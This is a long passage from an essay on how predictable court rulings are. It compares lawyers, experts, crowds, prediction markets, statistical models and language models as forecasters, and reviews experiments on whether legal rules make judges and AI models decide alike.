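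More experienced lawyers were just as overconfident as less experienced ones. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were 63% confident on average and met their goals 55% of the time, while those with ten years or less were 65% confident and met theirs 57% of the time. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that senior lawyers may take on harder cases, or that the profession rewards a confident manner at every age. They also cite a Dutch study by Malsch, in which specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners. Handling many similar cases may therefore teach a lawyer more than practising for a long time.

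Lawyers may also fail to learn because they remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. When the researchers phoned, they did not remind the lawyers of their goals. About 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, but only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were still pleased with the result. A weather forecaster who predicts a dry day has a much harder time believing she was right if it rains.

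The researchers tried to reduce overconfidence by asking some lawyers, before they gave a probability, to think of reasons why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without this exercise. Eighteen of the lawyers declined to give any reasons.

These results only partly measure how well lawyers predict courts, because 31% of the cases went to trial, while 59% settled and the rest ended in other ways, such as dismissal. A lawyer therefore had to consider how long her opponent and her client would hold out before settling, as well as what a judge or jury would decide. She could also influence the result by working harder or by settling for less. The analysis excluded 331 of the 859 lawyers who originally gave a forecast because their trials were postponed beyond the end of the study, so the results may not apply to slow cases.

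### Experts against six facts about a case

A forecaster without a client has less reason to be optimistic. For the Supreme Court's 2002 term, Theodore Ruger, Pauline Kim, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn set up a contest between legal experts and a statistical model. Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe how the model used six facts about each case:

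- which federal circuit it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn the ruling below (an employer, for example, or an injured person)
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

Collecting these facts requires little legal training, and the model did not use the text of any statute or precedent. The researchers used the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided to build classification trees, which are branching series of questions that end in a prediction. Two trees predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal or unanimously conservative. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted the justices' individual votes, and the forecast was the majority of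 those votes.

The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how crude the model was. It predicted that she would vote to reverse a liberal lower-court ruling in a contested civil rights case. That term, the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action in university admissions, one about a law school and the other about undergraduates. The six facts were the same in both, so the model predicted that she would vote to reverse both rulings. She did so only in the undergraduate case.

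The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate attorneys, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each forecast one or more cases in their own field before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question both sides' lawyers. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and could consult anything else.

The model correctly predicted 75.0% of case outcomes (51 of 68), while 59.1% of the experts' individual forecasts were correct (101 of 171). The experts were slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, with 67.9% correct compared with the model's 66.7%.

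The experts predicted individual votes about as well as the model but predicted case outcomes much less accurately, because they were worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. In a five-to-four case, an expert could predict the other eight votes correctly, miss O'Connor's and be wrong about who won.

The experts' loss to the model is less decisive than it looks from the headline figures. When Martin and colleagues used the experts' majority view on each case, accuracy was between 59% and 66%, depending on how they treated ties. The gap was no longer statistically significant if they counted ties as wrong or filled them in at the experts' usual success rate. The researchers had posted all the forecasts online before oral argument, but because of a programming bug, some of the model's original forecasts didn't match what its trees implied. They later replaced these forecasts,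 so the test was not quite as clean as one in which all forecasts stay fixed in advance.

The earlier model's accuracy may also have been unusually high that year. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) describes a later statistical model that predicted about 28,000 case outcomes from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes.

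The experts clearly beat the 2002 model on "judicial power", a category made up mostly of narrow procedural questions. In one such case, a worker had sued in state court under a statute that allowed suits in either state or federal court, and the Court had to decide whether his employer could move the case to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously affirm the lower court's ruling, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. The experts also did relatively well on votes in federalism cases, which concern the division of power between the states and the national government.

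Martin and colleagues think that procedural cases depend more than most on statutory text and precedent, which the experts could read but which were not available to the model. This is plausible, although the category contained only eight cases. The explanation suggests that knowing the written law helps a forecaster most when the justices have no strong political reason to prefer one side.

In other cases, the experts' extra knowledge may have distracted them. Large majorities of them said that the circuit a case came from and the identities of the two parties were unimportant to their forecasts, but these were three of the model's six inputs. Lawyers also learn to concentrate on a few leading precedents, while the model gave equal weight to all 628 past cases.

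### How to build a crowd

One expert's errors may cancel out another's, so a large group could do better than any of its members. The largest test of this idea is FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting Supreme Court votes that the law professor Josh Blackman launched in 2009. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) analysed six terms of its data, from 2011 to 2016, covering 7,284 participants, 425 cases and 636,859 predicted votes.

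Anyone could play for free, and the top prize ranged from a trophy to $10,000. Unlike the experts in 2002, participants could keep revising their predictions after oral argument. The average participant took part in 1.09 terms, and only six people played in all six terms.

Katz and colleagues compared the crowd with a simple base-rate forecast they call the null model, which always guesses "reverse". Reversals are common because the Court chooses most of its own cases and usually takes one because it suspects that the lower court made a mistake. The null model was right on 64.6% of the FantasySCOTUS cases. Over the previous 35 terms, it would have been right about 63% of the time. If the 2002 term was typical, it would also have beaten the average expert in that term's contest.

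A simple majority vote of the participants, thousands of people who had joined a Supreme Court league, was right 66.4% of the time. The null model, which anybody could apply without knowing what a case was about, got only about eight fewer of the 425 cases right, so the majority vote had a skill score of 0.05.

Katz and colleagues did much better by being selective. To build a crowd, they first chose whose predictions to count. They could require a minimum number of past cases or a minimum past accuracy, keep only the highest-ranked participants, or require statistical evidence that a participant had beaten the null model. They could then weight everyone equally or give more weight to people with better records or more experience. For each case, they used only results that were already public when the Court ruled.

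| Method | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 64.6% |
| Majority of all participants | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate participant so far | 65.7% |
| Follow the most accurate participant with at least five past cases | 72.8% |
| Best crowd model | 80.8% |

Following the current leader probably fails because a newcomer who has predicted one case correctly has a perfect record. Requiring five past cases removes the luckiest beginners and raises accuracy by seven points. The best model used the 22 most accurate participants who had predicted at least five cases. It weighted each by e^(−0.1 × rank), so the top participant's prediction counted about eight times as much as the 22nd's.

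### The best of 277,201 models

The 80.8% figure overstates how accurate a crowd would be in future. Katz and colleagues built 277,201 models by varying the filters and weights, then picked the one that scored best over the six terms. Each model made its forecasts using only past information, but the choice among models used all the results. In 2011, nobody could have known that 22 people would be the best crowd size.

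The best score among many models reflects luck as well as skill. If every model would be right 74% of the time in the long run, chance alone would typically move a model's score on 425 cases about two points up or down. The models overlap heavily because they all reweight the same people's predictions. Even if they behaved like only 100 independent models, the luckiest would be expected to score about 79%.

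The average model is a fairer guide, and it beat the null model by 9.5 points, for an accuracy of about 74%. Katz and colleagues ran 277,193 models, partly to show that the crowd's success did not depend on one lucky choice of model, and all but eight beat the null model. This is reassuring, but the results are not independent, because every model was tested on the same cases with the same participants.

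Someone choosing sensible settings in advance might have done a little better than average. The most successful models formed a broad group, and Katz and colleagues say that a reasonable first guess, such as ten people with at least ten past cases each, would have been in that group. The true accuracy of a well-built crowd is probably between 74% and 80%.

Later terms offer a check because nobody could have tuned a 2017 paper to fit them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law professors' blog to which Blackman contributes, reports that the FantasySCOTUS crowd was right in 83.05% of cases in the 2023 term and 76.36% in the 2024 term. Each term had fewer than 60 cases, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right about 73% of the time in the 2024 term, so the crowd beat that rule by only about two cases.

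The league has since shrunk. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman says he keeps it going mostly as a novelty. He thinks that new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt and that people now care more about how the Court rules than about who wins. He also says that AI has "completely obliterated all of our work", because an AI agent can now forecast a case far more accurately than his old algorithm, which needed hours of preparation.

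### AI forecasts of the Supreme Court

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes the best-documented recent AI forecaster. Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on lower court decisions, briefs and oral argument transcripts from cases in the 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on 56 cases from the 2024 term. He also refitted the six-fact model from 2002, with small changes, to test it on the current Court.

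| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 81% |
| Always guess "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| Six-fact model, refitted | 72% | 68% |

The six-fact model did slightly worse on cases than always guessing "reverse", so any advantage it had in 2002 did not last. Stiglitz's model got 46 cases right, five more than always guessing "reverse" and three or four more than the crowd. The crowd was well ahead on individual votes, so, as in 2002, the forecaster that got more votes right got fewer outcomes right.

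The model correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed the lower court's decision, and only one of the six unanimous affirmances. Stiglitz thinks that it defaults to "reverse" when a technical case provides little useful information, much as a sensible person would.

The comparison favours the crowd in one respect, because participants could read commentary and wait until just before the ruling, while the model had to forecast at the end of oral argument. But the test may also have accidentally helped the model. Stiglitz used leading language models to extract information from the briefs, and if any of them had been trained on text about the 2024 rulings, that information could have influenced the forecasts. He has been posting live forecasts of the 2025 term, which avoid this problem.

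Unlike earlier researchers, Stiglitz also checked calibration. The model's stated probabilities for individual votes were off by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.17. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who is certain of "reverse" every time. A tougher comparison is a forecaster who gives every vote a 65% chance of being "reverse", which would score about 0.23, closer to the model's score but still worse.

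Other results are mixed. Stiglitz mentions a study by Haim and others in which general-purpose language models, without fine-tuning, correctly predicted 76% to 82% of outcomes in the 2023 term, slightly behind that year's FantasySCOTUS crowd. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term and concluded that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment and had little to do with analysing the case. Newer models may do better, but a higher accuracy score alone would not show that they had overcome this problem.

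The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. The 2002 model had a similar weakness in procedural cases. Language models can process the statutes and precedents that the 2002 model did not use, but these four still seem to have relied too heavily on the justices' politics.

A single impressive forecast can mislead for the same reason as a high average. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police used cellphone location records to identify a suspect. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, recalls that reporters covering the oral argument expected the Court to allow the practice. The Court instead ruled six to three that obtaining the records was a search, and so subject to constitutional limits. According to The National Law Review,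 three legal AI tools had all predicted a reversal before the ruling. Anyone who always guesses "reverse" would have made the same prediction, even though it looks prescient beside the press reports.

There is less evidence on courts other than the Supreme Court. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested language models on 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but it mainly assessed the quality of their reasoning, which law students graded. Thirty cases would also be too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model got 80% of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 90s.

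Some newer tests record forecasts before the court rules, so a model cannot have already seen the answer. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete against SCOTUSbot, The Economist's tool for forecasting major cases. However, a contest limited to major cases provides little evidence about accuracy on the technical ones that models have had trouble predicting.

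Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee the Court's rulings "shows we're way too predictable", the Washington Examiner reported. Stiglitz points out that legal theorists usually count predictability as a virtue, because people can follow the law only if they can tell what it requires. But his model was right about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, and he thinks this is because those rulings often follow familiar ideological lines. Sotomayor therefore has a point, since that kind of predictability would not help people much in working out what a statute requires of them.

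### How a price becomes a probability

Prediction markets also collect many people's forecasts, but traders lose money when they are wrong. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance would buy it, expecting an average profit of 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% would rather sell. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and observers interpret a resulting price of 40 cents as a 40% probability.

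A prediction market is in effect a crowd model in which traders choose their own weights, since they can buy a thousand contracts when they feel sure or stay out when they don't. Traders who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet next time, so past accuracy also counts, at least indirectly. FantasySCOTUS has no trading, so its researchers had to weight the forecasts themselves.

The price is only an approximate probability. Trading fees can discourage people from correcting small errors. Money may also be tied up for months until a court rules, so a trader may refuse to pay 40 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 40% chance of paying out. And wealthy traders move the price more than poor ones, whether or not they know more.

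### The tariff case

The largest prediction market on a legal question at the time concerned *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allowed the president to impose sweeping tariffs. The act lets him "regulate" importation in an emergency but does not mention tariffs, so the dispute was partly about what "regulate" covers.

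The two biggest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, opened trading on the case on 2 September 2025, and traders staked more than $10 million. Until the end of October, the odds of a government win were roughly 40% to 50% on Polymarket and sometimes fell into the 30s on Kalshi. The odds didn't change much when either side filed its brief.

On the morning of oral argument, 5 November, the government's odds of winning were about 40%. They fell to 18% before the challengers' lawyer began to speak, then settled at about 25%. Early in 2026 they rose into the mid-30s and fell again. In February the Court ruled against the government, holding that the act does not authorise tariffs.

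Traders seem to have learned more from an hour or so of the justices' questions than from two sets of written arguments. The briefs may have told them little new, since the lower courts had already heard the case. But Stiglitz's results also suggest that oral argument is informative, since his model was noticeably less accurate when he trained it without the transcripts. The justices' questions can still suggest the wrong outcome, as they did in *Chatrie*.

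The market price implied a 25% chance that the government would win, and the government lost. This result is almost no evidence about whether 25% was the right price, because defeat was the likelier outcome whether the true chance was 10%, 25% or 40%. A commentator who had called defeat certain would have seemed more accurate than the market in this case, but would look foolish the first time such a prediction failed.

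Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. To test a price of 25%, a researcher has to collect cases priced at about 25% and count how often the event happened. Even with 100 such cases the result would be imprecise, because the event could easily happen in anywhere from 17 to 33 of them if the market were perfectly calibrated. Narrowing the margin of error to five points either way would take almost 300 cases. The Supreme Court decides around 60 argued cases a year, and only a few of them would have a price near 25%.

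### Evidence from other markets

No published study seems to have scored a large number of markets on court rulings, so the evidence for their accuracy comes mostly from markets on other subjects. By contrast, *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Polymarket's calibration, covered 188,509 resolved markets.

Prediction markets seem to forecast economic data well. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment were about as accurate as the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasters. Kalshi claims in its own study that its average error on inflation was 40.1% smaller than that of consensus forecasts, although the company has an obvious interest in the result. In another study, described in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy*, Kalshi was most accurate on elections and economic indicators and less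 accurate on sports and on which words Donald Trump would say next.

It is hard to know which of these a court ruling resembles. Like an election, it attracts informed people and produces a lot of public evidence beforehand. But a small group of justices decides it in private, and they and their clerks know the result before the public does. Semafor notes that the surest way to make a market accurate is for someone who already knows the answer to trade. If a clerk did that, the price would become more accurate, but it would reflect leaked information rather than anyone's ability to predict a court.

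People also disagree about how to score markets. DL News reports on a study of every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in the last five weeks of the 2024 US election. The researchers used measures such as the Brier score, which heavily penalise confident errors. One reply was that markets should be tested on calibration instead. But a market could be well calibrated by pricing "reverse" at the historical reversal rate in every Supreme Court case, which would not help anyone predict a particular case.

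### Thin trading and disputed wording

A market needs enough traders to correct mistakes in its prices. In a thin market, one large order can move the price, and other traders may not care enough to move it back. Somebody might place such an order to create a headline about a case. In a busy market, the distorted price should attract traders who can profit by betting against it, but most legal disputes will never have a busy market. Hardly anybody would trade on a dispute about two beehives, which doesn't affect whole industries as the tariffs did. Regulation can further reduce the number of traders. In 2022, US regulators made Polymarket wind down some of its US markets, though it has since won approval to serve Americans through brokerage firms.

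The wording of a contract is another problem, because a trader may be forecasting how the exchange will read its own rules as well as what the Court will do. Polymarket and Kalshi asked whether the Court would "rule in favor of Trump's tariffs", and each had to write rules about what would count. The Court might have upheld some tariffs and struck down others, or sent the case back to a lower court on a procedural point, but a contract would still have had to pay one side or the other.

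Researchers face the same problem, but they can exclude cases without a clear outcome. The Court heard argument in 76 cases in the 2002 term, and Martin and colleagues dropped eight because three were dismissed, two ended in a tied vote, and three were too ambiguous to classify. They also counted a ruling as "reverse" if the Court reversed any part of the decision below. Katz and colleagues left out cases that settled or that the Court dismissed. The published accuracy figures therefore cover only disputes with a fairly clear outcome, although a lawyer's client may get one of the outcomes these studies excluded.

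A client may not learn what he wants to know from a correct forecast of who will win. Suppose traders in a prediction market correctly predicted that the beekeeper would win his case. If he won only because the town filed its complaint too late, he still would not know whether bees are livestock or whether he could safely buy a third hive.

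## Studies of whether rules make judges decide alike

Accurate forecasts of rulings don't show that the written law decided them. Researchers can test the law's influence directly by giving judges the same dispute and changing only the law that applies. If the law settles the dispute, judges under the same law should agree, and their rulings should change when the law does.

### One car accident under two laws

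Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious case about a car accident. A woman had suffered severe injuries as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

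Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a precise rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a broader standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived, because South Dakota's highest court had ruled that way in earlier cases. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas and the pair lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Finally, they made either the woman or the driver more likeable, which should have made no difference.

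The judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard less than half the time. Whether the woman or the driver was more likeable had no detectable effect. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, later reanalysed the decisions, and their percentages imply these counts of judges who followed the law:

| | Law requires the full $750,000 | Law requires the $250,000 cap |
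|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | 7 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota standard | 16 of 25 | 6 of 23 |

Only 13 judges worked under the Wyoming rule. The 77% is 10 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. If rules and standards worked equally well, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Klerman and Spamann therefore say they found "at best weak evidence" that the law matters or that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

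Even 77% is low for a rule that depends only on where a car crashed. If each judge has a 77% chance of following it, two judges will reach the same result about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if they decided by coin toss.

The judges followed the law much more often when it gave the woman her full damages (23 of 33) than when it imposed the cap (9 of 28). Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to leave a disfigured woman with a third of what she had lost. They note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. Habit may also have played a part. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a law blog, Klerman and Spamann say that judges under the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the accident's location instead, the usual American approach before the 1960s.

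Posner and Saran doubt that all the South Dakota departures were mistakes. One judge noted that the car came from a Kansas rental company and that the woman was treated in Kansas, and dismissed the pair's shared home state as "trivial". The standard arguably permits that reasoning, but if it permits both answers, the woman's damages depend on which judge she gets.

### Precedents and likeable defendants

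An earlier experiment tested precedent, the main way courts make a vague law more definite. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the dispute was over whether he could be convicted without having aimed his help specifically at its crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported upholding his conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it. The researchers also made the defendant either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

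The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the conviction, but they upheld it 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, though it seems to have influenced them most.

The 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, so each group had only about eight people. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to disagree with them. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same materials to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. The precedent was therefore clear enough to use, and the judges' failure to follow it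 needs another explanation.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a larger experiment, with 299 judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, which makes it harder to attribute the earlier result to a small sample. The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant traits and of a suggested prison term, and they could rule out that it was much larger than those effects. Judges in common-law countries, where precedent is supposed to carry special weight, did not differ from the rest in this respect.

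These judges worked alone for less than an hour, without clerks or colleagues, on a case that no higher court would review. In real cases, judges know that an appeal court may reverse them and that lawyers will read their reasons. Klerman and Spamann take their results to mean that law has limited force when nothing outside the judge enforces it. This is a narrower claim than saying that law has no influence. In their review of the field, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) found few direct tests of law's effect and described the effect in those tests as "puzzlingly weak".

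Other evidence is more favorable to judges. Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers* describes a study of about 1,500 people, including 253 judges, in which judges reached a consensus on legal problems that divided the general public. These results can both be right, because judges may agree due to shared training and a shared professional outlook, even if changing the text in front of them has little effect on what they decide.

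### Asylum and the choice of judge

Real courts provide a different kind of test when similar cases reach different judges largely by chance. US immigration courts are the best-known example. Under the national standard, an asylum applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, but each judge decides whether the applicant is telling the truth and whether the fear is well founded.

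The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 595,795 asylum applications in *Asylum Seekers* (2017). Judges at 28 immigration courts heard these applications between 1995 and 2014. Judges in New York granted more than half the applications, while judges in Atlanta and Omaha granted fewer than 5%.

Some of that gap exists because applicants differ from court to court. After adjusting for the characteristics it could measure, GAO estimated that a typical applicant's chance of success still varied across courts by 29 percentage points if she had applied on her own initiative, and by 38 points if she had applied to avoid deportation.

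Comparisons within a single court are more informative, because its judges hear cases from the same pool of applicants. In a 2008 analysis, GAO found that in 14 of 19 courts, people who applied on their own initiative could be at least four times as likely to succeed with one judge as with another. The same was true in 13 of 19 courts for people resisting deportation.

More recent figures show even wider gaps. TRAC (2024), a research centre at Syracuse University that compiles immigration court records, reported that one San Francisco judge denied 1.3% of asylum applications over about six years while another denied 91.6%. These are the court's two most extreme judges, and the extremes will be further apart in a court with many judges. TRAC's earlier *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* found that the median gap between a court's harshest and most lenient judges was 56.8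 percentage points across 48 courts.

Judges' caseloads also differ in ways that applicants' nationality does not capture. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* notes that judges denied asylum to 93% of Guatemalans who spoke Kekchi best, but only 57% of those who spoke Mam best. A judge who hears mostly one group could therefore look harsh or lenient without being either. Such differences seem very unlikely to explain a 90-point gap in one city, though they could account for a good part of a typical gap.

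Asylum decisions have recently become much more predictable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026), judges denied 50% of the claims they decided in June 2024 and 94% of those they decided in June 2026. Someone who always predicted denial would have been right half the time in the first month and nearly every time in the second. Judges must also disagree less on average, since few of them can be granting many claims.

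A clearer rule is not the obvious cause, because the statutory test dates from 1980. Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that more than 200 immigration judges left or lost their jobs in 2025 and early 2026, and that the administration removed judges who granted asylum often. However, TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) notes that the grant rate was already falling under President Biden. Changes in policy and in who applies probably contributed too. In any case, a government can make judges decide alike by choosing and pressuring them, without making the central legal test any clearer.

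### Prison sentences before and after the guidelines

The asylum figures cannot show what would happen if lawmakers replaced a standard with detailed rules. Federal sentencing comes much closer to showing this, because Congress tightened the rules in the 1980s and the Supreme Court loosened them in 2005.

Before November 1987, a federal judge could often choose any sentence from probation to a long statutory maximum. The federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect that month, replaced most of that freedom with a table. A judge works out the seriousness of the offence on a 43-level scale, places the offender in one of six criminal history categories, and reads off a range of months. The top of the range generally exceeds the bottom by no more than six months or 25%, whichever is greater.

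In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) compared the average sentences of federal judges in the same courthouse. Federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so over many cases these judges should see similar offenders, and differences in their average sentences should mostly reflect the judges. In 1986 and 1987, the expected difference between two typical judges was about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, under the federal sentencing guidelines, it was about 11%, or 3.9 months.

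That reduction is real but modest for such a detailed set of rules. Other legal changes in the same years, including the mandatory minimum sentences that Congress set for many drug crimes, may have contributed to it. The figures also cover only judges. Under the guidelines, a prosecutor's choice of charge strongly affects the sentencing range, so some of the disparity may now come from prosecutors' decisions, where it is harder to measure.

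In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they no longer had to stay within it. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared randomly assigned cases from before and after the change and found that disparities between judges had roughly doubled.

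The two changes together are better evidence than either alone, because a trend that happened to make judges decide more alike in the late 1980s is unlikely to have reversed just when the rules became weaker. *Booker* is especially useful because it left the text of the guidelines much the same but gave appeal courts less power to hold judges to them. This fits Klerman and Spamann's suggestion that judges follow law more closely when somebody enforces it.

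Similar sentences can still be unfair. For many years the guidelines punished crack cocaine far more severely than powder cocaine, and judges who applied them faithfully reproduced that difference in their sentences. If some of the disparity after *Booker* came from judges who refused to apply that difference, many people would consider that part an improvement.

### Agreeing on the literal text

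Pressure to decide alike comes from appeals and from the need to reach the same answer as people one cannot consult. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs for reasons of hygiene, and a customer brings in a pet pig. The rule's wording allows the pig, but its purpose suggests excluding it. Two waiters who have never discussed pigs may have different ideas about hygiene, but both know that a pig is not a dog, so they can more easily reach the same answer by following the wording.

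Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, tested this idea in studies with 5,794 participants. They first asked people in 15 countries about cases in which a rule's words and its purpose conflicted. People mostly went by the words, though how strongly varied by country. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople and were less influenced by their moral views of what the person in the case had done. In a later game, two players who could not communicate had an incentive to give matching answers, which made them rely more on the literal text.

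The game may explain why precedents and rules had so little effect in Spamann's experiments, where judges gained nothing by agreeing with each other. A judge in a real court knows that hundreds of colleagues are applying the same statute, and that a higher court will notice if they decide differently. But the players were not judges deciding cases, so this is only a plausible guess.

Literal reading can help people agree only where the words are reasonably clear. "Dog" excludes pigs, but it is largely unclear whether "livestock" includes bees, so two judges trying to match each other's answer would still have to guess.

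### Language models given the same cases

A court system that replaced every judge with the same large language model might still get inconsistent decisions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that the models of early 2025 often gave different answers to the same question, even when set to be as predictable as possible. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, summarised the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked each model 20 times which side should win.

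| Model | Questions with mixed answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counted as mixed if even one answer in 20 differed from the rest, so these figures somewhat overstate how erratic the models were. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning in them. The model had given the arguments different weight each time.

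Claude was more consistent than GPT-4o, giving mixed answers on about a quarter as many questions, but it agreed with the court no more often. High agreement would be surprising on cases that divided the judges, and the summaries may have left out important facts. Still, a user who got the same answer from Claude every time they repeated a question would have learned almost nothing about how the court had ruled.

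Posner and Saran have since tested models on both of Spamann's experiments, which are useful because each was designed to have a known legal answer. For *Judge AI* (2026), they ran GPT-4o 100 times on the war crimes case. The model upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent supported doing so, but also in about three-quarters of runs when precedent supported reversal. The defendant's character had no detectable effect on its decisions. They conclude that the model behaved more like the law students than the judges, though it followed precedent less faithfully than that comparison suggests. When they repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

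They also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 17 or 18 in every version of the case, while the share of real judges who upheld it ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the version. Applying the law and predicting what judges will do are separate skills, as Hart's disagreement with Holmes would suggest, and GPT-4o was much worse at predicting.

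*Silicon Formalism*, which a journal accepted in October 2026, tested newer models on the car accident case. GPT-5 was given the same materials as the judges, word for word, and decided each of the eight versions 25 times. It followed the law in all 200 runs.

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
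| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Posner and Saran compare these scores with the judges' 52%. That is slightly unfair to the judges, because about four in five of them had the harder South Dakota standard, while the models faced the rule and the standard equally often. With an equal mix, the judges would have scored about 61%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would still have scored far higher, and stronger models have come out since.

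The 200 runs are more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges, and they all concern one accident. The case was also designed to have a right answer, which makes it easier than an appeal that split the judges. A perfect score shows that the best models can reliably identify and apply a fairly clear legal doctrine, but not that they would give stable answers to the 500 divided cases. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for judges to use at all.

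Posner doubts that following the law so strictly makes a model a better judge. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he observed that law students are just as strict and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He thinks experienced judges know when applying a rule would produce a bad result. This may be true of the damages cap, which many of them avoided, but it is a poor defence of the war crimes decisions, where judges went easier on a man for reasons that none of them wrote down. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own rulings.

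Posner also said that in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin", but courts do not let human judges do this either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench.

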